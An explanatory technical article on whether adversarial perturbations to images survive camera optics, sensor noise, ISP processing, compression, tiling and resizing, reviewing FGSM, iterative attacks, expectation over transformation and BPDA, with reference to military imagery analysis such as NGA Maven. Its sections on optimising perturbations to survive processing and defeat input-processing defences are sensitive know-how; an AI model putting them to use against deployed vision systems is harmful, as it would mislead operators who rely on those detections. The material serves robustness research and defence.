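# Survival of adversarial image perturbations through cameras, compression, resizing, tiling and video sampling

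## From the scene to the model: the steps an image passes through

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, intended to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Unlike ordinary noise, it is calculated pixel by pixel from the workings of a model, and people often cannot see it. In most research on the subject, the experimenter computes the altered pixels and gives them directly to the model. Imagery from drones, satellites and other cameras first passes through lenses, sensors, compression software and resizing, each of which changes pixel values. A perturbation that works on the exact pixels may therefore fail by the time the image reaches the model. How often that happens depends on the perturbation, the steps and their order.

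The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with about 60% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99% confidence. Goodfellow explained in a later article, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, that they had changed the 32-bit decimal numbers the network takes as input, and that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. Ordinary image files store 8-bit values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving the altered panda as such a file would have rounded the perturbation away.

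### Computing a perturbation

Attackers work within a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon): the largest change they allow to any pixel, usually on the 0 to 255 scale. With a budget of 8, each colour value may move up or down by at most 8 steps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, enforce the budget with a clipping rule. For an original image $X$ and an altered version $X'$, the rule sets each value to

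$$\mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\{X'\} = \min\{255,\; X+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X-\epsilon,\; X'\}\}$$

so that no value strays more than ε from the original or leaves the valid range. They kept to budgets of 16 or less in most of their experiments, because viewers perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they perceive them at all.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain why such a small perturbation can be enough. The model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the shift grows with the number of inputs, and an image has a great many. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum.

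A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance it behaves nearly enough as if it were. The attacker needs only the right direction for each pixel, and gets it from the gradient of the loss. The loss, $J(X, y)$, is a number that measures how badly the model's output for image $X$ fits the label $y$. Its gradient, $\nabla_X J$, gives the effect on the loss of a slight increase in each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of full size in the direction that makes the loss for the true label grow:

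$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

The method is cheap, since it needs one gradient calculation, but crude. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), its purpose is speed and not the smallest possible change. Kurakin and colleagues refined it by taking many small steps of size α, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result to the budget:

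$$X_0^{adv} = X, \qquad X_{N+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\Big\{X_N^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{true})\big)\Big\}$$

Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong answer. Kurakin and colleagues chose the class that the model considered least likely for the image, $y_{LL}$, and stepped towards it by reversing the sign:

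$$X_{N+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\Big\{X_N^{adv} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{LL})\big)\Big\}$$

On untouched digital files, the iterative methods are clearly more effective. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and reported its accuracy on separate random samples of 102 images. At a budget of 16, it labelled 36.3% of images correctly after the fast method, 28.4% after the basic iterative method and 1.0% after the least-likely-class method. Its accuracy on the unaltered images was between 79% and 85%. Processing can reverse the ranking of the methods because the iterative ones rely on finer patterns.

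Every formula above needs a gradient, which is computed from the model's weights. An attack that uses those weights is a white-box attack. A black-box attack uses only the system's outputs, or a different model as a stand-in. Stand-ins work because a perturbation made for one model often fools another, even one with a different design and different training data, so an attacker can train their own model and develop the attack on it. Neither term covers knowledge of the processing chain, meaning every step between the scene and the model's input. An attacker may have the weights and still not know how the operator compresses or resizes images.

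The basic method has changed little. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) attack vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on overhead imagery. They assume the victim model's weights are unavailable, so they compute the perturbation on several stand-in image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers. Their target is a second picture rather than a wrong label, and they minimise the distance between the encoders' representations of the two pictures. They still update the perturbation with the clipped sign step from 2016.

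### The chain, in order

Defence and intelligence agencies already run models of this general kind on a large scale. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, operates NGA Maven, a programme that uses computer vision to detect and identify objects in images and video. Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, told a House subcommittee in March that the programme had produced millions of detections, had more than 30,000 active users and incorporated more than 40 tools from the armed services and combatant commands. The related Maven Smart System combines drone video and satellite imagery with intelligence reports and maps. Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) that the whole Marine Corps has had access to this system since October.

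Pierson (2026), a former NGA director for analysis, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that US organisations still rely mainly on human-centred workflows for imagery. An analyst may therefore review a wrong detection before it has consequences, but may have no reason to look at an image in which the model missed something. Maven uses such models, but the experiments in this section all used other models, so they are not evidence that perturbations work against Maven.

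*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, gives the fullest description of the steps inside the camera. Light from the scene passes through one or more lenses to the sensor, a grid of elements that measure light but not its colour. A mosaic of tiny filters covers the grid so that each element records a single colour. The most common arrangement is the Bayer pattern, in which each block of four elements has one red filter, one blue and two green. A readout circuit then converts the measurements to digital values, and many sensor chips also correct defective pixels or remove some noise.

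The raw readings go to the image signal processor (ISP), the camera component that turns them into an ordinary colour image. Its main step is demosaicing, which estimates the two colours that each sensor element did not record. The ISP typically also reduces the number of bits per pixel, and it may correct colour and tone, remove more noise, and crop or scale the picture. Every pixel value is then partly an estimate from its neighbours, which makes a pattern that depends on exact values less likely to survive.

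Compression comes next, often inside the ISP. Lossy formats save space by discarding fine detail, and video formats also store many frames as differences from other frames. The operator then transmits and stores the file. Exact copying leaves the image unchanged, but a service along the way may decode it and compress it again.

The remaining steps prepare the image for the model. A satellite scene is usually too large to process whole, so software cuts it into tiles. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study led by researchers at the RAND Corporation, used satellite image tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. Each pixel covered a 30-centimetre width of ground, known as the ground sample distance, so each tile showed a square about 154 metres across. With video, software may instead keep some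 frames and drop the rest. It then resizes the tile or frame to the dimensions the model accepts.

A vision-language model's image encoder divides the picture into small blocks and represents each block as a vector, called an image token. Another module then converts these vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside the words of a question. Conventional object detectors do not need this extra conversion.

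Real chains depart from this order. An ISP may shrink an image before compressing it, and an operator may tile a scene before or after sending it. The order matters because a perturbation that survives compression at full size may not survive the same compression after the image has been shrunk.

### Where an attacker can enter

The steps a perturbation must pass through depend on where the attacker adds it. The table follows the typical order above. "Possibly" means that the answer depends on the particular chain.

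| Step | Attack in the scene | Attack on the stored or transmitted file | Attack at the model's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens, lighting, weather | yes | no | no |
| Sensor and ISP | yes | no | no |
| Compression at the camera | yes | no | no |
| Recompression on the way | possibly | possibly | no |
| Tiling or frame sampling | yes | yes | no |
| Resizing | yes | yes | no |
| Conversion to image tokens, where the model uses them | yes | yes | yes |

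An attack placed in the scene has to survive every step, and the attacker cannot control the light, the distance or the camera angle. Faint changes spread over a whole image are poorly suited to this route, because an attacker cannot adjust the brightness of an entire landscape by a few steps. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a visible, confined pattern optimised to fool a model, often printed and placed in the scene. Because the patch does not need to be invisible, its maker can change the pixels inside it by any amount. Kurakin and colleagues did test faint perturbations by printing whole images and photographing the prints, and some of the perturbations survived. Hartnett and colleagues did not succeed with printed patches filmed from a drone.

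An attacker who alters the image file bypasses the camera, but the altered pixel values must still be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Saving the file in a lossy format compresses it once more. The operator may then tile, sample or resize it. Kühr and colleagues also describe an attack that injects manipulated image data into the connection between a camera and its processor, so the data still passes through the ISP.

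An attacker who alters an image at the model's input sets the exact numbers the model receives, as in the panda example, because no processing steps remain before the model. This case is the easiest to study but the hardest to imagine in practice. Hartnett and colleagues call an intruder altering images inside a defender's network "a bit unrealistic or impractical", since somebody with that much access could do far more destructive things than edit pixels. In a footnote, they describe a digital case they find more relevant, in which the attacker adds perturbations to images as they travel from the service that collects them to a second service that processes them.

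This argument is based on motives and access, not measurements, and it gives little weight to stealth. An intruder might prefer an unnoticed misreading to damage that reveals the intrusion. Still, the argument seems right about which digital case deserves most attention. An attacker between two services controls a file, not the model's input, so the perturbation has to survive whatever the processing service does to that file. Success rates measured at the model's input will tend to overstate what such an attacker could achieve, unless the attacker has allowed for the later steps.

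### The destruction rate

To measure how much a processing step undoes, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate: the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly again after a transformation. Let $C(X, y)$ equal 1 if the model assigns image $X$ to class $y$ and 0 if it does not, and let $T$ stand for the transformation, such as JPEG compression. For $n$ images with true classes $y^k$, the rate is

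$$d = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\,\big[1 - C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\big]\; C\big(T(X^k_{adv}), y^k\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\,\big[1 - C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\big]}$$

The destruction rate is the fraction of successfully attacked images that the model classifies correctly again after processing. It includes only images that the model classified correctly when clean. For example, a model might classify 90 of 100 clean images correctly. If the attack fools it on 72 of those 90, and it classifies 54 of the 72 correctly again after compression, the destruction rate is 54/72, or 75%.

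The other 18 of the original 90 images remain misclassified. A weaker attack that initially fooled the model on 36 images, with a destruction rate of 50%, would also leave 18. A low destruction rate therefore does not by itself make an attack dangerous, and comparing attacks also requires the number of initial successes.

The gap is larger for targeted attacks, because the destruction rate counts an image as destroyed only when the correct class returns. Suppose an attacker wants a photograph of a dog classified as an airplane, and after compression the model classifies it as a wolf. The attack has failed, yet the image counts as undestroyed. If only 5 of the 18 undestroyed images still gave the attacker's chosen class, the targeted attack would have survived in 5 of 72 cases, about 7%, while the destruction rate would suggest a 25% survival rate. Object detectors need a different measure,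 because the attacker wants objects to vanish or false ones to appear, and a single correct class per image captures neither.

Processing can also cause errors itself. In one of the photography tests by Kurakin and colleagues, printing and photographing lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 85.3% to 79.8%. If an adversarial image is still misclassified after processing, the processing may have caused the error rather than the perturbation. If compression alone made the model misclassify 9 of the 90 clean images in the example, it would probably do the same to about 7 of the 72 attacked images even if it removed the perturbation entirely, and 7 is a good part of the 18 that stayed misclassified. A destruction rate is therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on unattacked images put through the same processing.

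## Why processing removes some perturbations, and how others are optimised to survive

A perturbation survives a processing step if it has pushed the image far enough past the point where the model changes its answer, and if the step does not take too much of that push away. Both quantities are easiest to calculate for a linear classifier of the kind Goodfellow and colleagues analysed. With image values $x_i$ and weights $w_i$, its score is

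$$s(x) = w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The classifier outputs one label when this score is above a threshold and another when it is below. Images whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary.

### Deliberate changes against random ones

An attacker who moves every value by the full budget ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by

$$w \cdot \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w) = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

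where $\lVert w \rVert_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of the weights.

Now suppose that a noisy sensor changes the values instead, adding to each an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. These errors mostly cancel out, but in a single image they still move the score up or down by a typical amount of

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \sigma \lVert w \rVert_2$$

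where $\lVert w \rVert_2$ is the L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of the list of weights.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, a common input size, has $d = 150{,}528$ values. If the weights are themselves random draws from a Gaussian distribution, and σ equals ε, the deliberate shift exceeds the typical random one by a factor of

$$\frac{\lVert w \rVert_1}{\lVert w \rVert_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{d} \approx 0.80 \times 388 \approx 310$$

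Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, proved that the ratio approaches this value for randomly chosen weights as the number of inputs grows. Their formulas also predicted quite accurately how much random noise would change the answer of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier.

Even in the linear model, whether a perturbation survives noise depends more on how far it overshoots the decision boundary than on its size. Taken literally, the factor of 310 means that an overshoot of just 1% of the total shift is 3.1 times the typical effect of noise with σ equal to ε, so the noise would carry the image back across the boundary only about once in a thousand trials. If the attacker stopped exactly on the boundary, noise would undo the attack about half the time.

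### Why real networks are less extreme

Neural networks follow the linear model rather closely around unaltered images. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that if the decision boundary is nearly flat, a random perturbation must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest adversarial one to change the classifier's answer, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. They also predicted that an attacker limited to $m$ randomly chosen directions should need a perturbation $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one. The average lengths they measured for two ImageNet classifiers were within 4% of this prediction, even when $m$ was only 1% of $d$.

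Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, by starting from mistakes on noisy images. In a linear model that misclassifies a fraction μ of noisy copies of an image, the nearest error lies at a distance of

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.23. In a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Most of the test images they examined on real networks lay close to this linear prediction.

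Small changes to an attacked image can restore the correct classification. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) computed the smallest perturbations they could that reduced two classifiers to 0% accuracy. They then processed the attacked images in several ways, including adding random noise, reducing the number of colour levels and compressing the images by discarding frequencies. At its best strength, each method brought accuracy back to about 85% on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and about 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean, unprocessed images.

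So processing restored the correct label for roughly nine in ten of the images that the models could classify before the attack. If the decision boundary were flat, noise would have succeeded only about half the time. This is likely because a minimal perturbation puts the image in a thin region of the wrong class, with the right class on most sides. Consistent with this, Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the model's confidence curved about ten times as sharply around attacked images as around originals.

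An earlier paper, *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), reports that adversarial images are not isolated, and that escaping the adversarial region completely took noise considerably stronger than the original distortion. This is compatible with Dziedzic and Krishnan's finding, because their processing also changed the images by much more than the attack had, and restoring the correct classification for most images is easier than restoring it for all of them.

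An attacker can make an adversarial image more stable by pushing it deeper into the wrong class. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked an ImageNet classifier on 1,000 images in two ways. The ordinary attack produced images whose predictions changed so much under Gaussian noise that the change distinguished them perfectly from natural images. The second attack added a term to the objective that penalised such changes. After about 100 optimisation steps, its images were as stable under noise as natural ones. They also lay further from the decision boundary, since it took more gradient steps to move them into another class.

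A larger perturbation can survive processing even if it wasn't optimised to do so. Dziedzic and Krishnan describe a "recovery window", the range of processing strengths that remove the perturbation but leave the picture recognisable to the model. The window narrows as the perturbation grows, until any processing strong enough to remove the attack also ruins the model's accuracy.

### Four ways to lose a perturbation

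Noise leaves the perturbation in the image and adds an unrelated change to the score. Filtering removes part of the pattern, rounding deletes changes that are too small to store, and a spatial shift preserves the pattern but moves it to pixels where the model has different weights. The type of distortion hardly matters for minimal perturbations, and Dziedzic and Krishnan found that its size mattered more. The type becomes important for perturbations that push the image further past the decision boundary, because a filter can completely remove a pattern that withstands a lot of noise.

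**Filtering.** Blurring and shrinking are linear filters, meaning that each output value is a weighted sum of input values. If the matrix $H$ stands for the filter and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the score after filtering is

$$w \cdot H(x + \delta) = w \cdot Hx + w \cdot H\delta$$

Only $H\delta$, the part of the perturbation that the filter passes, can affect the result. Suppose a model scores a two-pixel image with weights 4 and −1, and each pixel can change by at most 1. The perturbation (+1, −1) raises the score most, by 4 + 1 = 5. If a blur then replaces both pixels with their average, the two changes cancel and the score doesn't shift. The perturbation (+1, +1) raises the unfiltered score by only 4 − 1 = 3, but the blur doesn't alter this perturbation, so the shift is still 3.

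Blurring first removes patterns with high spatial frequency, such as those that alternate from pixel to pixel. *Guessing Smart* (2018) says that most attack methods produce such patterns, which spatial transformations often dampen. However, according to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), perturbations computed for a normally trained model spread evenly over all frequencies, so removing high frequencies should not be expected to stop a worst-case attack. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that the typical frequency depends on the dataset, and that the early success of blurring and JPEG compression misled researchers into thinking of perturbations as high-frequency.

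These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In a two-dimensional image, the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction contains only one sixteenth of the components. A strong blur therefore removes most of a perturbation spread evenly across frequencies, but an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in the low frequencies that the blur preserves.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested attacks restricted to low frequencies. The attacks used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, and changed only the lowest-frequency patterns, in one setting about 18% of all the patterns. The targets included the four best defences from a 2017 competition, which denoised, randomly resized, warped or smoothed each image before passing it to a classifier trained on adversarial examples. Against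 these defences, low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones, and the winning denoiser gave no protection against them.

Perturbations with the same restriction worked less well than unrestricted ones when the researchers computed them directly on an ordinary classifier with no processing in front of it. A smooth pattern therefore helps only when processing would remove a rough one before it reached the model, or when the model has learned to resist rough patterns.

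**Rounding.** An original image from a file already has whole-number pixel values, so rounding affects only the perturbation. A change of 0.4 becomes 0 and a change of 0.6 becomes 1. Software that cuts off the decimals instead of rounding treats increases and decreases differently. A pixel raised from 100 to 100.9 returns to 100, while one lowered from 100 to 99.8 becomes 99.

Franceschi and colleagues treat rounding errors as random noise and predict that they should barely affect classifiers. In their tests on 8,000 images, VGG-19 classified most of them the same way even when they were rounded to about 3 bits, far coarser than an ordinary file. The approximation works for clean images but fails for very small perturbations. If every change is below half a rounding step, the rounding error is the exact opposite of the perturbation and cancels it, whereas random noise would only obscure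 its effect.

Rounding does not change a perturbation of 8 whole steps per value. It does affect attacks that minimise the total change. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) note in *Walking on the Edge* that these attacks now make such small changes that rounding alters them substantially. They criticise most papers for letting an attack output decimal values that an image file cannot store. Their method rounds during the optimisation and rescales each step so that the rounded perturbation keeps the intended size. *DMS* (2024) proposes using the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down.

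**Spatial shift.** If the camera moves slightly or software crops the image differently, each change lands on a neighbouring pixel. In the linear model with independent random weights, the signs of the perturbation then match the signs of the weights only by chance. A shift of one pixel reduces the effect from $\epsilon\lVert w \rVert_1$ to about $\epsilon\lVert w \rVert_2$, so the perturbation loses its 310-fold advantage over random noise.

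Image models are less sensitive to small shifts than this. Many apply the same weights at every position, so their response partly shifts with the picture, and a smooth pattern changes little when it moves by one pixel. Shifts, rotations and changes of scale still weaken perturbations a lot. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, cites earlier experiments in which perturbations from standard methods often stopped working after minor transformations, and introduces the best-known method for making perturbations survive them.

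### Optimising for the average transformation

Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), changes what the attacker optimises. A standard targeted attack looks for an altered image $x'$, close to the original $x$, for which the model gives the target class $y_t$ a high probability. EOT starts from a set $T$ of transformations that the image might undergo, each with some likelihood, and looks for the altered image that does best on average over all of them:

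$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon$$

Here $t(x')$ is the altered image after transformation $t$, $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over transformations drawn from $T$, and $d$ measures how different two images look. The bound ε limits the average visible difference after transformation, not the largest change to a single pixel. In practice, Athalye and colleagues subtracted a penalty for visible difference from the objective instead of enforcing a strict limit.

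Nobody can compute the average over every possible rotation or brightness, so the optimisation works with samples:

1. The attacker draws a batch of random transformations from $T$ and applies each one to the current version of the image.
2. The model processes the transformed copies, and the attacker computes the gradient of the objective for each, working backwards through both the model and the transformation to the original pixels.
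3. The attacker averages these gradients, adjusts the pixels in the direction of the average and clips them to the valid range.
4. The attacker repeats the procedure with a new batch until the perturbation works on most fresh samples.

The two-pixel image shows how averaging changes the outcome. Suppose half the images reach the model unprocessed and half arrive blurred. The table gives the shift in score each perturbation produces.

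| Perturbation | Unprocessed | Blurred | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1) | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (+1, +1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the attacker needs a shift of more than 2, the perturbation that is best for unprocessed images fails half the time, while raising both pixels always works. EOT finds this second perturbation by averaging the gradients for unprocessed and blurred images. For unprocessed images the gradient is (4, −1). For blurred ones it is (1.5, 1.5), because each pixel contributes half of its change to each output. The average is (2.75, 0.25), and both values are positive, so the attacker should raise both pixels.

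The logarithm in the objective strengthens this preference for consistency. If one perturbation gives the target class a probability of 99% under one transformation and 1% under another, and a second perturbation gives it 50% under both, each averages 50%. But their average log probabilities are −2.3 and −0.7, so the second perturbation scores much higher under EOT.

### From digital images to a printed turtle

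Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had used. They first attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target class. To imitate printing and photographing a picture, they combined rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, movement within the frame, brightness changes and random noise. Under 1,000 new random transformations per image, the model chose the target class 96.4% of the time on average and the correct class 0.9% of the time. It classified the original photographs correctly 70.0% of the time under the same transformations.

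In the next experiment the researchers altered the surface colouring of three-dimensional computer models. The transformation was now the rendering of the object from some angle, distance and lighting. They used 10 objects with 20 target classes each and tested every combination on 100 random poses. The classifier chose the target class in 83.4% of cases on average. The standard deviation was 21.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for flat images, so some combinations of object and target class evidently resisted the attack.

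Finally, the team 3D-printed two objects in colour, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. They added camera noise, stronger lighting changes and errors in the printed colours to the simulated transformations. They then photographed each object 100 times while moving around it.

| Printed object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
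|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The model classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the perturbation caused the errors, not printing or photography. Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target. For the turtle, the most common after the target, "rifle", were "revolver" and "holster".

The experiment shows that a perturbation can survive a real camera from many angles, but it covers only two objects, and the researchers chose the viewpoints by hand. Each photograph showed one object at close range, whereas an object in a satellite image may be only a few pixels wide, which leaves much less room for a pattern.

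### When a step has no usable gradient

EOT needs a usable gradient through every transformation. Rotation, scaling and brightness changes provide one, but rounding does not. A tiny change to a pixel value usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and an optimiser that relies on it never updates the perturbation. Many compression programs include rounding steps.

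Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) solved this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes. The forward pass processes the image and computes the model's output, and the backward pass traces how each pixel influenced that output. BPDA runs the real processing step in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth substitute in the backward pass.

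The simplest substitute is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. It is suitable when a step $g$ leaves the image nearly as it was. If $f$ is the model and $\hat{x}$ the current image, then

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker processes the image, computes the model's gradient for the processed version and applies it to the unprocessed one. Researchers call this special case the straight-through estimator. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and each gradient step raises it by 0.3. After one step the value is 100.3, which still rounds to 100. After two it is 100.6, which rounds to 101. This changes the stored file, and the attacker computes the next gradient from the new value. With the true derivative of rounding, which is zero at each step, the pixel would have stayed at 100.

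The identity function is a poor substitute for steps that change an image a great deal, such as turning raw sensor readings into a colour picture. For these steps, an attacker can train a small neural network on pairs of images from before and after the step, so that it learns to reproduce the processed version. The network is differentiable, so the attacker can compute gradients through it. Researchers have built a model of a camera's image signal processor (ISP) in this way.

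A substitute for the processing step need not be perfect in the backward pass, since small errors in the gradient tend to even out over many steps. Errors matter more in the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the substitute in both passes, the attack became completely ineffective in one case and many times weaker in another. A perturbation that works against the substitute may fail against the real processing, and this shows up during optimisation only if the forward pass uses the real step.

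BPDA and EOT can also be combined, for example against a chain that resizes images at random and then compresses them. Both produce chain-aware attacks, which include the processing steps in the calculation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used them to defeat most of the input-processing defences they examined. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested a single step, their frequency-based compression. It kept accuracy as high as 50% when the attacker ignored it, but accuracy fell to 0% when they included its gradients in the attack.

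### The price of survival

Chain-aware attacks need more computation than standard ones. For the three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over 40 renderings at each step, where a standard attack needs only one gradient. To save time, they reused up to 80% of the renderings from one step to the next. BPDA adds more computation because its gradients are approximate, so the optimisation often takes more steps. This is probably a minor obstacle for an attacker with modern hardware and a single important image.

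The perturbation usually has to be larger as well. Athalye and colleagues found that withstanding rotation, movement and rescaling together takes a larger perturbation than withstanding rotation alone. By their measure of visible colour difference, the perturbations to three-dimensional objects were about 100 times as large per pixel as those to flat photographs. Some of their examples looked identical to the originals, but others had noticeable markings.

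Smooth perturbations are easier to see, because people notice broad patches more easily than fine grain. At a budget of 16, Sharma and colleagues found unrestricted perturbations imperceptible but could see the low-frequency ones. The $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule of Fawzi and colleagues roughly estimates how much larger a perturbation must be when it is restricted to low frequencies. An attacker confined to a random 18% of the available directions would need a perturbation about 2.3 times as large, and one confined to 1% would need one 10 times as large. These figures are only a guide, because low frequencies are not a random selection of directions.

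A perturbation that withstands noise can also make an attack detectable, because it has moved the image unusually far from a decision boundary, and natural images tend to lie near one. Yu and colleagues built a detector that checks both whether an image withstands noise and whether it lies near a boundary. It caught at least 49% of attacked ImageNet pictures even when attackers knew about the detector and optimised against it, but it also flagged 20% of clean ones. That false-alarm rate would be hard to accept in a system that processes thousands of images a day.

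The most serious limitation is that the attacker has to guess the transformations. EOT offers no guarantee outside the set $T$, and if $T$ is too broad, no perturbation within the budget works for all of it. When Dziedzic and Krishnan computed attacks on CIFAR-10 for their frequency-based compression, the model still classified 79% to 83% of images correctly under five other kinds of processing. Attacks computed for strong random noise transferred much better, leaving accuracy between 3% and 39% under the other five. An attacker who does not know the processing chain may therefore do better to prepare for strong, unspecific disturbance, such as random noise, than for one particular step. The simulation must still resemble the real conditions, and patches optimised with EOT have failed when a drone filmed them in the desert.

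## Camera optics, sensor noise and in-camera processing

An attacker who puts a pattern in the scene controls the pixel values only indirectly, because the camera blurs the pattern, adds noise and changes its colours and contrast. Many faint perturbations computed without accounting for the camera stop working when photographed. Coarse patterns tend to remain effective more often, as do patterns optimised with the camera in the loop.

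### From light to pixel values

The losses begin in the air. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, describe the light that a camera receives from an object at distance $d$ as

$$I_d = I_{obj}\,e^{-\beta d} + P_{sky}\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $I_{obj}$ is the light leaving the object, $P_{sky}$ is the colour of the skylight and $\beta$ depends on how hazy the air is. Skylight adds the same tint everywhere on the object, while the factor $e^{-\beta d}$ shrinks every difference between neighbouring points. If the air halves the contrast, a pattern of 16 brightness steps arrives as one of 8.

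**Lens blur.** The lenses and an anti-aliasing filter spread each point of light over its surroundings. Without the filter, the sensor can record very fine stripes as false coarse ones. Each sensor element then averages the light that falls on its small square. The camera's design fixes the amount of blur in the image, so distant objects lose more detail. At twice the distance, an object covers half as many pixels in each direction and the same blur removes details twice as large, so at long range only the coarse parts of a pattern remain.

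**Sensor noise.** Photons arrive at random, so two identical exposures give slightly different readings. This is photon noise, or shot noise. The electronics that read out the sensor add an error of their own, called read noise. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), which describes a camera simulator, models a reading $Y$ as

$$Y = L + N, \qquad L \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(\mu), \qquad N \sim \mathrm{Gaussian}(0, \sigma_{read}^2)$$

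where $\mu$ is the expected signal. The variance of a Poisson variable equals its mean. An element that collects 10,000 photons on average therefore varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 photons varies by about 10, or 10%. A read noise of 5 would raise the second figure to about 11. If a pattern brightens both spots by 3%, the bright reading rises by 300, three times the noise, and the dark one by 3, about a quarter of the noise.

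The pattern may still work in the dark area. In the previous section's linear model, a perturbation a quarter as large as the noise would shift the score about 80 times as much as the noise typically does, though the difference is smaller in real networks.

**Denoising.** The ISP usually applies denoising, and a faint, fine pattern closely resembles noise. According to *ILLRAW* (2026), denoising can remove fine structures as well as noise, particularly in dark areas and near overexposed ones. In dim light, the denoiser may damage a perturbation more than the noise does.

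**Demosaicing and colour.** *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) gives a compact formula for a simple ISP without denoising:

$$I = \Gamma\big(M_{ccm} \cdot (\mathcal{D}(I_{RAW}) \odot g_{wb})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is demosaicing. White balance, $g_{wb}$, scales each colour to compensate for the tint of the lighting. The matrix $M_{ccm}$ converts the camera's colours to standard ones, and $\Gamma$ adjusts the brightness.

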